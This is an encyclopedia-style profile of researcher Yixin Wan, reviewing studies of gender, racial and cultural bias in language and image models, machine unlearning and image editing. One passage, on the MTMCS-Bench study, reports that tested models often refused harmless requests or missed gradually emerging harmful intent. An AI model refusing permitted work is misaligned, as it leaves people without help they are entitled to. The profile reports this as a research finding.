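# Yixin Wan: career and research on social bias and machine unlearning

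## Who is Yixin Wan, and what has their career been so far?

Yixin (Elaine) Wan is a PhD student in computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where Professor Kai-Wei Chang advises them. Wan studies generative AI models, which produce text or images. Much of their research is on how to measure and reduce social bias in what these models produce. A smaller part, which began at Amazon in 2024, is on how to remove chosen information, such as private or copyrighted text, from a trained model. On their homepage, Wan describes the common aim as improving the controllability, fairness and factuality of text and image generation.

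Both problems matter in practice. People already ask chatbots to draft documents that affect someone's prospects, and biased wording is hard to spot in any single document. Developers cannot delete a page from a finished model, because the model does not store its training text as separate pages.

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), which lets it write text. A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description. Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model portrays or treats people according to gender, race or culture. Researchers measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of test inputs and scoring rules for comparing models or methods. Machine unlearning removes chosen information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

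### Education and internships

Wan studied applied mathematics at UCLA from September 2018 to March 2022, with a second major in economics, and stayed there for a PhD. Their résumé lists June 2022 as the start of the PhD (Wan, 2025), but elsewhere they have given September. Wan spent that summer at Microsoft, so they probably began doctoral study in September.

During the Microsoft internship, at Microsoft Research Asia from May to September 2022, Wan worked on removing noise from audio rather than on bias. The work focused on knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger and stronger one. Wan published the resulting method, ABC-KD, at the speech conference Interspeech in 2023 with Yuan Zhou, Xiulian Peng, Chang and Yan Lu.

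Wan's next internship, at Amazon from June to September 2023, appears only in the résumé. There Wan describes a self-designed project on hallucination, the tendency of a language model to state things that are false or unsupported. The project examined whether hallucination is associated with low certainty, measured over a whole response instead of token by token, and whether that link could help reduce nonfactual answers. The dblp bibliography page *Yixin Wan* lists a matching paper from October 2023, written with Fanyou Wu, Weijie Xu and Srinivasan Sengamedu, on dialogue systems that answer from supplied knowledge. According to its title, sequence-level certainty reduces hallucination. The paper, which later went to a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, is good reason to believe the internship took place.

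Wan returned to the company in June 2024 as an applied scientist intern with Amazon AGI, this time working on unlearning. They built sets of text for a model to forget and to retain, tested existing methods on them for a research competition, and developed Selective Unlearning, which applies the forgetting step only to tokens judged specific to the unwanted material. Wan's résumé ends this internship in September 2024, while another of their listings ends it in November.

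In June 2025 Wan joined Tencent AI Lab, near Seattle, to work on image editing under Lei Ke and Wenhao Yu. (The résumé has June 2024, almost certainly a slip, since it would put Wan at Amazon and Tencent at once.)

### MotionEdit

The Tencent internship produced a dataset, a benchmark and a training method for changing what the subject of a picture is doing while leaving the rest unchanged. A typical instruction is "Make the woman drink from the cup." Image editors of 2025 could recolour a coat or swap one object for another, but on instructions like this they often kept the old pose or distorted the person.

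To learn the task, a model needs matched pictures from before and after a movement. For *MotionEdit*, Wan, Ke and colleagues (2025) took these from two public collections of AI-generated videos, made with Google's Veo-3 and with Kling AI. They cut the videos into three-second windows and took the first and last frame of each. They then used Google's Gemini model to check every pair and discard those in which the camera had moved, the subject had disappeared or almost nothing had changed. For each remaining pair, a language model turned a description of the change into an instruction. The resulting dataset has 10,157 examples, of which 1,015 form the test set. The average movement between the two pictures was 0.19 on the team's scale, compared with 0.03 to 0.07 in five older datasets. One drawback is that the videos are synthetic, so the "correct" answer is a video model's rendering of how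 a body moves.

The training method, MotionNFT, relies on optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each pixel moves between two images. For each edit that the model attempts, the method computes the flow from the original picture to the edit, and the flow from the original to the true later frame. It then measures how far apart the two flows are:

$$D = \alpha D_{\text{mag}} + \beta D_{\text{dir}} + \lambda M_{\text{move}}$$

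$D_{\text{mag}}$ is the mismatch in how far pixels move and $D_{\text{dir}}$ is the mismatch in direction, with most weight on the pixels that move most in the true pair. $M_{\text{move}}$ penalizes edits that barely move anything, since a model could otherwise avoid large errors by returning the picture almost unchanged. The Greek letters are fixed weights. To get a reward, the method rescales $D$ to lie between 0 and 1, subtracts it from 1, and rounds to the nearest 0.2.

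That reward supplies half of the training signal. The other half is a grade from a multimodal language model, one that takes in images as well as text. An existing technique, DiffusionNFT, converts the combined reward into a number $r$ between 0 and 1 and trains the image model to minimise

$$r\,\lVert v^{+}-v\rVert^{2} + (1-r)\,\lVert v^{-}-v\rVert^{2}$$

Image models of this kind start from noise and move step by step towards a picture, and $v$ is the direction that leads to the sampled edit. $v^{+}$ blends the model's current prediction with an older copy's, and $v^{-}$ is the same blend shifted the opposite way. Training makes the model more likely to repeat such an edit when $r$ is near 1 and less likely when $r$ is near 0.

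Wan and colleagues tried the method on two open image editors. Gemini's scores, out of 5, rose from 3.84 to 4.25 for FLUX.1 Kontext and from 4.65 to 4.72 for Qwen-Image-Edit. Most of FLUX.1 Kontext's gain came from training with the language model's grade, which alone raised its score to 4.20. The optical flow reward made a clearer difference to the team's motion alignment score, out of 100. FLUX.1 Kontext scored 53.73 before training, 54.58 with the grade alone and 55.45 with both. But that score uses the same comparisons of distance and direction as the flow reward, so training on the reward was bound to raise it somewhat.

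The results on general editing ability also contain a small discrepancy. Wan and colleagues write that the method improved or maintained performance in every category of an outside benchmark. But in their own figures, Qwen-Image-Edit's score on action edits, the category closest to MotionNFT's purpose, fell from 4.03 to 3.87, even as its overall score rose from 4.08 to 4.20. The dataset may be the more lasting contribution. Wan, Ke and colleagues (2026) released the code and both the training and test data for the version of *MotionEdit* that appeared at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

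### Present role

As of May 2026, Wan's latest role on record is PhD student at UCLA. A copy of Wan's homepage from that month still calls the Tencent internship current, but its newest news item dates from December 2025, the month Wan has elsewhere given as the end of the internship. Two papers at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main annual conference on language processing, also list UCLA as Wan's only affiliation. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did so in January, and *InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025), a study of cultural bias, still did in its April 2026 revision.

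### Collaborators

Chang is by far Wan's most frequent collaborator. In November 2026, the ACL Anthology, the field's archive of papers, had 22 entries on its *Yixin Wan* page, including volumes Wan helped edit. Chang shares 20 of them, including all of Wan's main studies of bias in text and images.

Nanyun Peng, an associate professor at UCLA who reports directing a laboratory for language understanding and synthesis, worked with Wan and Chang on two bias studies in 2023, one on reference letters written by LLMs and the other on chatbots that adopt a persona. Jieyu Zhao co-authored the persona study and had already worked with Wan on automated scoring of spoken English. That project, led by Alexander Kwako, was Wan's first research on bias. The team compared test-takers of similar proficiency to see whether a scoring system based on BERT, an early language model, treated some groups differently.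 A preliminary study in 2022 covered a single question and found no statistically significant difference by gender or race. The 2023 follow-up found a moderate difference by native language among pupils in grades 9 to 12, which BERT appeared to widen, but by very little in practical terms.

Wan has worked on images with Di Wu. A 2024 paper concerned the historical accuracy of generated pictures, while VisRet, which ACL published in 2026, is about finding existing pictures. Search systems often match pictures poorly to a written query that depends on pose or viewpoint, so VisRet first generates a picture from the query and then searches with it. When the search used CLIP, a widely used model for matching text with images, this raised a standard measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, by an average of 0.125 across four benchmarks.

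Anil Ramakrishna and Rahul Gupta worked with Wan on unlearning. Ramakrishna mentored Wan at Amazon AGI, and Gupta managed the internship. Both co-authored the Selective Unlearning paper, the unlearning benchmark LUME, and the report on the competition, a task at SemEval-2025.

Wan's more recent collaborators include Zheyuan Liu and Meng Jiang at the University of Notre Dame. MTMCS-Bench, on which Wan is the third of seven authors, tests whether models that process images can detect harmful intent when it emerges over several turns of conversation. In one example, the picture shows people near the edge of a cliff, and the user asks harmless questions about who is standing where, then asks which part of the rock might give way. Each unsafe dialogue is paired with a safe one that has nearly the same wording, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues tested 15 models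 and found that they tended either to miss gradual risks or to refuse harmless requests.

### Fellowship, workshops and the 2026 tutorial

Wan received an Amazon AI fellowship in September 2025. The UCLA Computer Science Department's *2025 CS Amazon Fellows* lists Wan among six doctoral students from the department, out of fifteen from UCLA's engineering school. The fellowship funds each student for 2025–26 and 2026–27 and pairs them with a mentor at Amazon. The universities chose the fellows, with guidance from Amazon to favour research with a tangible effect on practical problems. Amazon has employed Wan twice and now helps to pay for the doctorate. Readers may want to bear this in mind, particularly for the unlearning papers, which Wan wrote with Amazon staff.

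Wan's other main commitment outside their own papers is TrustNLP, a small but growing annual workshop on trustworthy language processing. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of the workshop's six editions, counts 8 papers in the first proceedings and 41 in the latest, with fairness as the most consistent theme. In 2024 the workshop gave its best short paper award to a study by Wan and Chang of how language models describe men and women of different races. Wan's résumé lists them on the workshop's program or organising committee that year, so the paper's later acceptance at the main ACL conference is more independent evidence of its quality. Wan was program chair in 2025 and co-edited the proceedings in 2025 and 2026. ACL's call for the 2026 edition, held in San Diego on 4 July, lists Wan as an organiser alongside Chang, Ramakrishna and Gupta.

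A tutorial at the same conference treats Wan's two main subjects together. *Knowledge Control for Responsible Generative AI* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses "knowledge control" for any technique that selectively changes or removes a model's behaviour after training, without retraining it in full. These techniques include unlearning, knowledge editing (which replaces a stored fact with another), and interventions that steer a model while it runs but leave the model itself unchanged. On this view, a stereotype and a leaked home address pose a similar problem, because in both cases the developer wants to remove something the model has learned without damaging the rest. The nine presenters therefore treat forgetting, retention and fairness as goals to balance against one another.

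The two halves of Wan's research work quite differently, though grouping them is useful for teaching. Selective Unlearning alters the model, while Wan's remedies for bias mostly correct a model's output without changing the model, for instance by having a second model criticise a draft or by rewriting the biased sentences.

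## What did Wan's studies of generated text find about social bias?

Wan's four main studies of generated text cover reference letters, chatbots that play a character, descriptions of people of different races and genders, and interviews set in different countries. They tested only models from 2024 or earlier, and current models may write differently.

### Reference letters

In 2023 people were beginning to use ChatGPT to draft recommendation letters. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) asked whether such letters change with the candidate's gender. Social scientists had already found that people tend to describe men in agentic language, as assertive, influential and ready to lead, and women in communal language, as caring, helpful and good at keeping up relationships. Employers tend to view agentic descriptions of a candidate more favorably.

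In a preliminary test, ChatGPT wrote 120 letters from only a name, gender, age and occupation. For the main test, the team took biographies from Wikipedia and made a male and a female version of each by swapping names and gendered words. Because both versions describe the same career, a consistent difference between the letters must come from the gender cues. The team checked whether four models could produce usable letters and kept two, so the main results cover 6,028 letters by ChatGPT and 4,228 by Alpaca, a model from Stanford.

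Classifiers then labelled every sentence as formal or informal, positive or negative, and agentic or communal. The team compared the average percentages for men and women with a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the amount that chance would typically produce. The difference was clearest for agency, with t-values of 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca, far beyond what chance would explain. Wan and colleagues also report that both models wrote more formally and more positively about men, but they accept any result with a p-value below 0.1. ChatGPT's difference in formality and Alpaca's in positivity each had a p-value of 0.07, which does not meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

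To study word choice, the team calculated an odds ratio for each noun and adjective:

$$\frac{\mathcal{E}^m(a_n)}{\sum_{a_i^m\neq a_n}\mathcal{E}^m(a_i^m)}\Bigg/\frac{\mathcal{E}^f(a_n)}{\sum_{a_i^f\neq a_n}\mathcal{E}^f(a_i^f)}$$

$\mathcal{E}^m(a_n)$ is the number of times the word $a_n$ occurs in letters about men, and the sum below it counts all the other words of that type. The second fraction uses the same counts for letters about women. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "reliable" makes up 30 of 1,000 adjectives in the letters about men and 10 of 1,000 in those about women. The odds are 30/970 and 10/990, and their ratio is about 3.1, so the word is relatively more common in the letters about men. A ratio below 1 means it is relatively more common in those about women.

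ChatGPT's most male-leaning nouns included "expert" and "integrity", and its most female-leaning ones included "beauty" and "delight". But the ratio used to rank these words is unstable for rare words, because one or two extra uses can change it greatly. That may be why "orange" is among Alpaca's most male-leaning adjectives.

Wan and colleagues also looked for "hallucination bias", meaning gender bias that spreads or grows in the sentences a model makes up. They found these sentences by using a separate language model to check whether each sentence of a letter was implied by the biography it was based on. In ChatGPT's letters, the made-up sentences about men were more formal and positive than the letters as a whole, and those about women were less agentic. They concluded that hallucination amplifies gender bias.

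The published figures only weakly support that conclusion. Each test checked only for higher scores in men's letters or lower scores in women's. Wherever a result was not significant, its p-value was 0.99 or 1.00, which means the difference ran strongly the other way. So ChatGPT's invented sentences about women were also more formal and positive, and those about men were also less agentic. Alpaca's invented text also differed from the rest of the letter in the same direction for both genders.

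The study drew press coverage while it was still a preprint. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT Replicates Gender Bias in Recommendation Letters*, Wan called the gender biases significant and said generative AI platforms are "propagating those biases" found in the workplace. Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, was not surprised and doubted that anyone could remove the bias from the training data. The article illustrated the finding with lists of single words, which are weaker evidence than the difference in agency.

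A separate experiment from the same period had more mixed results. For *What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, 2024), a team at Emory University and other institutions preregistered its hypotheses and then generated 1,400 letters with ChatGPT-3.5, most of them by combining 200 historically popular US names with six prompts. The team counted words from fixed lists and found that letters for female names contained more communal or doubt-raising language on four of the six prompts.

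The gender difference in agentic language depended on the wording of the prompt. Women's letters had less agentic language than men's when the prompt asked for a letter for "a kind colleague award", but more when it asked for one for "the hardworking and compassionate colleague of the year award". The short and long prompts about a career award produced the same reversal, and neither prompt about a research position produced a difference. Word lists miss agency that a writer expresses in other words, so Kaplan's results are not directly comparable with Wan's. They do suggest that Wan's clearest finding might not hold for every wording of the prompt.

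### Chatbots that adopt a persona

A user can also ask a chatbot to speak as a particular kind of person. Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Personalized Stochastic Parrots More Dangerous?*, tested whether this makes its replies more harmful. They wrote 162 personas, some generic ("an Asian person") and some specific ("Yumi from Japan"), and tried them on ChatGPT, Alpaca, Vicuna and the older chatbot Blender. They left out two models that sometimes declined to answer, so the results describe chatbots that are less likely to refuse.

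The team scored each reply as pass or fail on five aspects of harm. The table gives the average pass rate across the four models.

| Aspect | A reply fails if it is | With a persona | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | offensive | 94.45 | 93.72 |
| Toxic continuation | toxic, after a toxic prompt | 83.09 | 87.63 |
| Regard | disrespectful towards people | 70.28 | 69.15 |
| Stereotype agreement | positive in tone, after a stereotype | 60.77 | 61.11 |
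| Toxic agreement | positive in tone, after a toxic prompt | 80.14 | 81.20 |

On average, then, a persona made little difference except after toxic prompts. Persona bias, as the team defines it, is about how much the pass rate varies from one persona to another. Their summary score takes the variance across personas for each aspect and averages the five:

$$\text{Macro HDS} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathrm{Var}_j\big(S_i(M,p_j)\big)$$

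Here $S_i(M,p_j)$ is the pass rate of model $M$ on aspect $i$ with persona $p_j$. ChatGPT varied most and Vicuna least. In three of the four models, stereotype agreement varied more than any other aspect. A persona raises this score whether it makes a model abusive or unusually polite, so a high score does not by itself mean the model is more dangerous.

The two agreement measures are also rough. A sentiment classifier judged only whether a reply sounded positive, so it would count a cheerful disagreement as agreement and miss a bitter agreement. Wan and colleagues give an example of harmful agreement in which Alpaca, told that Bangladesh has many sweatshops, says it is aware of this. Many readers would take that reply as a statement about working conditions.

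### Language agency by gender and race

Wan's next study again examined agentic and communal language, using a better classifier and adding race. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) introduced the Language Agency Bias Evaluation (LABE), a benchmark of 5,400 prompts. Of these, 2,400 ask for a biography, 2,400 for a reference letter and 600 for a student's review of a professor. Each prompt states the person's gender, from two options, and race, from four. In the paper's final version, published at ACL in 2025, Wan and Chang tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral.

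To train the classifier, Wan and Chang had ChatGPT write an agentic and a communal version of sentences from Wikipedia biographies. Two people then labelled the rewritten sentences, and Wan and Chang removed the ambiguous ones. The classifier labelled 91.69% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 46.65% for word-list matching and 66.49% for the classifier from the 2023 letter study. Its accuracy on ordinary letters could be lower, because the test sentences came from the same process as the training sentences and the classifier must label even a neutral sentence, such as "I highly recommend her", as agentic or communal.

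LABE subtracts the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones, and uses the variance of that gap across groups as the bias score. In ChatGPT's reference letters, 57.92% of sentences about men and 53.26% of sentences about women were agentic. The gap was 15.85 percentage points for men and 6.52 for women. With two groups, the variance is half the squared difference between the gaps, or about 43.5, which matches the reported score of 43.56. So a score that looks large can reflect a difference of less than five percentage points in agentic sentences.

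For every model and task, texts about men were more agentic than texts about women of the same racial group. The racial pattern was less consistent than the title suggests. White men had the most agentic descriptions in five of the nine combinations of model and task, Asian men in three and Hispanic men in one. Black women had the least agentic descriptions in five and Hispanic women in four. The widest range was in Llama 3's professor reviews, where 47.39% of sentences about Asian men were agentic, compared with 29.96% of those about Black women.

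Wan and Chang also report that intersectional bias, measured across all eight combinations of gender and race, was higher than gender or racial bias alone. This was true on average for each model. But most of the increase comes from how the bias is calculated, because the variance across eight groups includes both the gender gap and the racial gap. The increase is not strong evidence that models treat Black women worse than the two gaps together would predict.

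Wan and Chang's claim that LLMs show more gender bias than human writers holds better for some types of text than others. In professor reviews, the gap between reviews of men and women was 1.86 points in human writing and between 6.57 and 11.51 in the models' writing. In biographies, the gap in human writing was 10.12 points, higher than for ChatGPT and Llama 3 and slightly lower than for Mistral. Wan and Chang had no human comparison for reference letters because they could find no public collection, so they used the model-written letters from 2023 instead.

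### Attempts to correct the drafts

The simplest mitigation (a method meant to reduce a measured bias) is a prompt-based intervention, which only adds an instruction to the model's input. Wan and Chang added a sentence asking for no biases in language agency across gender or race. It lowered the overall bias score in five of the nine combinations of model and task and raised it in the other four. Llama 3's score for professor reviews fell from 60.19 to 9.48, while its score for biographies rose from 33.17 to 85.92. They attribute this instability to the models lacking knowledge of how to make a text fairer.

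Their own method, Mitigation via Selective Rewrite, gives the model more specific help:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The classifier labels each sentence as agentic or communal.
3. The model receives the draft and the labels, and suggests agentic replacements for the communal phrases.
4. These edits go into the draft, and the rest stays as it was.

This lowered the score in six of the nine combinations and gave the best result in five. But it makes the text about every group more agentic without making the groups equal. In Mistral's professor reviews, the share of agentic sentences rose from 47.86% to 64.73% for White men and from 37.95% to 51.34% for Black women, which widened the difference between them.

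Both comparisons rest on only 96 prompts per task, or about 12 for each combination of gender and race. Before any mitigation, Mistral's professor reviews had a gender bias score of 0.05 in this small sample, compared with 36.61 on the full benchmark. Such noise could explain much of the prompt's apparent instability and some of the rewriting's apparent success.

The rewriting can also change the facts. In one example, a professor who is "always willing to help her students" becomes one whose feedback on assignments drives "academic excellence". The prompt supports neither description, but the second is a stronger claim about her work. Someone writing a real reference letter would have to check each such edit.

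### Do these scores show harm to applicants?

The studies show that a model writes differently about people when only their gender changes, which is a good reason to check a draft. The difference harms an applicant only if a reader notices it and makes a worse decision because of it. Wan and colleagues did not ask employers to judge candidates from the letters in any of these studies. They rely on earlier research into letters written by people to connect such differences to readers' decisions.

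When Wan and Chang applied their better classifier to the 2023 letters based on full biographies, 57.47% of sentences about men were agentic, compared with 55.15% of those about women. That difference amounts to about one sentence in 43, so many individual letters would show no visible difference. The difference was roughly twice as large in letters written from only a few details, which suggests that giving a model real information about a candidate may reduce it. Even small differences can add up across thousands of applications, especially if employers are ranking otherwise similar candidates.

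The prompts also differ from ordinary use. LABE's prompts ask for letters about people described in the form "a 30 year old Black female podcaster", which few people would do, and most of its twelve occupations are in sport, entertainment or the arts. A direct test would be to give employers pairs of letters about the same career and compare whom they choose to interview.

### Insiders and outsiders

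InsideOut tests whether a model writes about a culture as an insider or an outsider. The model takes the role of a reporter and writes a script for an interview with a local person in one of ten countries. An "insider" script assumes shared experience and asks about the interviewee's own views, while an "outsider" script asks the interviewee to explain local customs. The benchmark has 4,000 prompts, split equally among the countries. A separate language model, o4-mini, judges each script. Wan and colleagues chose it after comparing several judges with two human annotators.

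They tested GPT-4o and small models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. On average, the models took an insider's position in over 88% of the US scripts. For Papua New Guinea, they took an outsider's position in 73% to 94% of scripts. The outsider share for India was lower, at 19% for Qwen and 51% for GPT-4o, so the models did not treat all non-Western countries as equally foreign.

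The Cultural Alignment Gap summarises the difference between the United States and the other nine countries:

$$\text{CAG} = \left|\,\text{CEP}_{\text{US}} - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{c\neq \text{US}}\text{CEP}_c\,\right|$$

$\text{CEP}_c$ is the percentage of scripts for country $c$ that the judge labels as outsider. For GPT-4o, it was 6.50% for the United States and averaged 58.22% for the other countries, a gap of 51.72 percentage points.

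The team gave GPT-4o relevant passages from Wikipedia or Reddit, in case the gap came from having less information about other cultures, but its scripts did not become fairer. The team then tried a longer prompt that listed fairness guidelines with examples, and three methods that revise a finished script. In the first, a single agent (a model assigned a particular job) reviews and corrects its own work. In the second, one agent criticises the script and another rewrites it. The third repeats a cycle of criticism, planning and rewriting up to three times. The team reports results for the third method only on GPT-4o, where it reduced the gap by 77.78%.

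The largest reductions, both measured on a subset of 500 prompts, were 89.70% for Llama with a single agent and 82.54% for Qwen with a critic and a rewriter. The table shows the underlying percentages of outsider scripts.

| Model and method | United States | Other nine, average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 13.04 | 55.87 | 42.83 |
| Llama, single agent | 77.27 | 81.68 | 4.41 |
| Qwen, original | 4.26 | 59.26 | 55.00 |
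| Qwen, critic and rewriter | 81.82 | 91.42 | 9.60 |

The gap closed mainly because the US scripts became outsider scripts too. The more elaborate methods were not always better than the prompt. The guidelines alone reduced Qwen's gap to 9.88, almost as low as the two agents did, and narrowed the gap in all five models. This result was much more consistent than that of the one-sentence instruction in LABE, although the two studies measure different things.

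Wan and colleagues define fairness here as taking a consistent position towards every culture, so the reductions succeed by their standard. They would not satisfy someone who objects to how models write about Papua New Guinea, because the share of Llama's scripts for that country written from an outsider's position rose from 96% to 100% after the single agent's corrections.

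## What did the image studies find about stereotypes and historical accuracy?

Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI's DALLE-3 produced gender stereotypes in pictures of two people together. They also found that asking it for diversity made its pictures of historical events less accurate. DALLE-3 dates from 2023, and newer models may behave differently.

### Two people in one picture

DALLE-3 often drew a woman when asked for a picture of one CEO. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) tested whether the stereotype of a male CEO would return if the picture also contained an assistant. Their Paired Stereotype Test asks for two people, one in a role stereotypically held by men and one in a role stereotypically held by women. Each pair gets two prompts, with the left and right positions swapped, so 20 occupations of each kind give 800 prompts. For comparison, they also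 requested three pictures of each occupation alone.

Three online workers judged whether each figure looked masculine or feminine. They agreed closely, with a kappa of about 0.9 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A question-answering model matched the workers well on single figures but scored only 0.06 on pairs. FairFace, a classifier that labels each face separately, scored 0.89 on pairs. Wan and Chang considered only two genders, explaining that they found no earlier research on image models' bias towards gender minorities.

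Wan and Chang's Stereotype Score is the percentage of figures that match the stereotype minus the percentage that do not, so 0 means an even split. DALLE-3 scored 10.00 for images of one person and 47.38 for images of two. They report that over 74% of the two-person images showed occupational gender bias. A score of 47.38 implies that about 74% of individual figures matched their stereotype, when half would do so by chance.

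Converting the scores into percentages of women shows why one-person prompts miss the bias:

| Type of role | Women when alone | Women in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically female | 75% | 73% |
| Stereotypically male | 65% | 25% |

When DALLE-3 drew people alone, most were women in both female-stereotyped and male-stereotyped roles, although in some jobs, such as mechanic, all were men. The female majority matched the stereotype in the first group and contradicted it in the second, so the two effects largely cancelled out in the overall score. When DALLE-3 drew people in pairs, the gender balance hardly changed in female-stereotyped roles, but men filled most of the male-stereotyped ones. All three construction workers drawn alone were women, compared with 15% of those drawn in pairs.

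The one-person score is imprecise, since it ranged from -5 to 20 across three rounds of 40 pictures. Wan and Chang also did not pair two roles with the same stereotype, such as a nurse and a receptionist. DALLE-3 may tend to draw two people as one man and one woman. That could explain why there were fewer women in the pairs, but not why the man was usually the CEO.

A second version of the test paired people in the same field but at different ranks, such as an accounting manager and an assistant. The score over 216 pictures was 18.98, compared with 4.62 for people pictured alone. A score of 18.98 means that about 59% of the paired figures matched the stereotype, a much weaker bias than for occupation.

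### Newer image models

Later studies have mostly used simpler prompts. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, analysed almost 2.3 million images from five models, but removed any that contained people of different genders, which are the images the paired test depends on.

Many newer models show a clear bias even when they draw one person. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, and 76.4% showed men. The share rose from 77.0% in the oldest version to 81.0% in the third, then fell to 70.1% in the newest. In a small comparison on five occupations, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 drew men in 68.5% of pictures, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. The comparison favours GPT-image-1 because Gupta and Brown chose the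 five occupations on which the Stable Diffusion models were most stereotyped. For *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), researchers gave Midjourney 134 occupational prompts that did not mention gender, and it drew a man for 73.9% of them.

Changing the setting of an image does not reliably reduce stereotypes. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) placed 92 occupations in ordinary and unrelated scenes. Three of the four models, including the recent Qwen-Image, drew every dancer as a woman in every kind of scene. The effect of wording depends on the model. According to *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), the word "corporate" produced more men and "beautiful" more women, but changes in wording hardly affected Qwen-Image.

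### The FairCritic feedback loop

Wan and Chang first tried adding a sentence to the prompt saying that anyone could hold either role, regardless of gender. On the most stereotyped occupations, the score fell from 92.00 to 26.00. On rank, the score went from 18.98 to -11.12, which meant that women now appeared in the senior roles more often than men. This new bias was smaller than the old one, but the instruction gave no control over the result. A similar sentence had also worked unreliably in LABE, their benchmark for text.

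Their alternative, FairCritic, responds to the bias it finds:

1. DALLE-3 makes several pictures from the same prompt.
2. A critic, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, judges whether the pictures as a group are biased.
3. If they are, the critic writes specific guidelines, for example to vary who holds which role.
4. DALLE-3 makes new pictures from the original prompt plus the guidelines.

The critic needs several pictures because one picture of a male CEO is not evidence of bias. The loop can repeat, but Wan and Chang ran it at most once because of the cost. The bias score fell from 47.38 to 2.00 for occupation and from 18.98 to 5.09 for rank. Some bias remained in the junior roles, which scored 11.40. For rank, the loop clearly did better than the plain instruction. The occupation results are harder to compare because Wan and Chang tried the instruction only on the five most biased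 occupations for each gender.

### When diversity makes a picture wrong

A picture of a real group should reflect the group's actual mix of races and genders, even if that mix is uneven. In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's image generator after it produced Black Vikings and Asian Nazis that users had not asked for. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy is lost when a prompt asks for diversity. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case pairs a historical event and a group of participants with a record of which races or genders were present and which was most common.

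The team's own illustration is the Founding Fathers of the United States. A case about them at the signing of the Declaration of Independence would go through the pipeline like this:

1. GPT-4o, asked for events in a given region and period, proposes the signing and the group.
2. It writes search questions about the group's racial make-up, and the pipeline adds one for each race.
3. A search collects relevant passages from Wikipedia.
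4. GPT-4o answers from those passages and cites its evidence. The team discards answers without any. Here the label would be White, both as the most common race and as the only one present.
5. The image model receives a request for the faces of representative Founding Fathers "from diverse racial groups".
6. FairFace assigns each face in the picture to one of seven races, and the pipeline compares the result with the label.

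Suppose the picture has three White faces, two Black and one East Asian. The most common race is correct, so the first measure, dominant accuracy, is 100%. The second, involved accuracy, is the share of the seven races that are correctly included or left out. Black and East Asian faces are wrongly included, so the score is 5/7, or 71%. The third, an F1 score, also falls when races are wrongly included or missing, but weights the errors differently. The last, diversity divergence, is the number of races shown minus the true number, divided by seven. In this example it is (3 - 1)/7, or 29%, and the ideal is 0.

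Two student volunteers checked 130 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

The team tested DALLE-3 and Stable Diffusion 2 with two diversity instructions. They report that divergence rose by 181.66% on average and factual accuracy fell by 11.03%. The divergence figure sounds more dramatic than the underlying results because it averages DALLE-3's 57% increase for race with its 307% increase for gender, where divergence started very low. DALLE-3's involved accuracy fell by about eight percentage points for both race and gender. The published results may contain a copying error, because all four gender scores for one instruction are identical for the two models.

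A further difficulty is judging race from a generated face. For *FACT-OR-FAIR* (2025), a later study with Wan as a co-author, Huang, Yan and colleagues compared FairFace with human labels on 100 generated pictures. It was wrong about gender in roughly 2% of cases and about race in 20%. At that rate, about three in four pictures with six faces would have at least one wrong label, and a single error can add a race that is not there. This may be partly why DALLE-3 seemed to show 1.3 races too many even without a diversity instruction. The loss of accuracy is probably real, since the same errors affect pictures made with and without the instruction, but the absolute scores for race are unreliable. (DeepFace, the classifier that Gupta and Brown used, misjudged gender in 21% of cases in the same check, although they found only two errors in 50 of their own pictures.)

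Wan and colleagues acknowledge that FairFace can respond to misleading features. Their study uses "race" and "gender" to mean traits visible in a picture, not anyone's identity.

### Adding historical facts to the prompt

The team's remedy, Fact-Augmented Intervention, gathers historical facts before DALLE-3 generates an image. In one version, GPT-4o describes the racial make-up of the Founding Fathers using only its training, and turns that description into an instruction for DALLE-3. In the other, it bases the instruction on passages from Wikipedia. DALLE-3 then receives the instruction together with the request for diversity. If the images then showed only White faces, involved accuracy in the example would rise from 71% to 100% and divergence would fall to 0.

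These are DALLE-3's results, averaged over the two diversity instructions:

| Prompt | Race: involved accuracy | Race: divergence | Gender: involved accuracy | Gender: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9 | 19.0 | 78.4 | 5.2 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.5 | 29.7 | 70.7 | 21.2 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 63.9 | 22.3 | 70.9 | 22.5 |
| With facts from memory | 63.5 | 24.1 | 79.2 | 7.1 |
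| With facts from Wikipedia | 69.0 | 14.7 | 78.4 | 4.7 |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did little to improve accuracy for gender. The language model's output sometimes identified the participants as all men, but then included a plan to add women because the prompt contained a request for diversity. Facts from the model's memory recovered the lost accuracy for gender. For race, those facts worked no better than ordinary reasoning, and facts from Wikipedia worked best.

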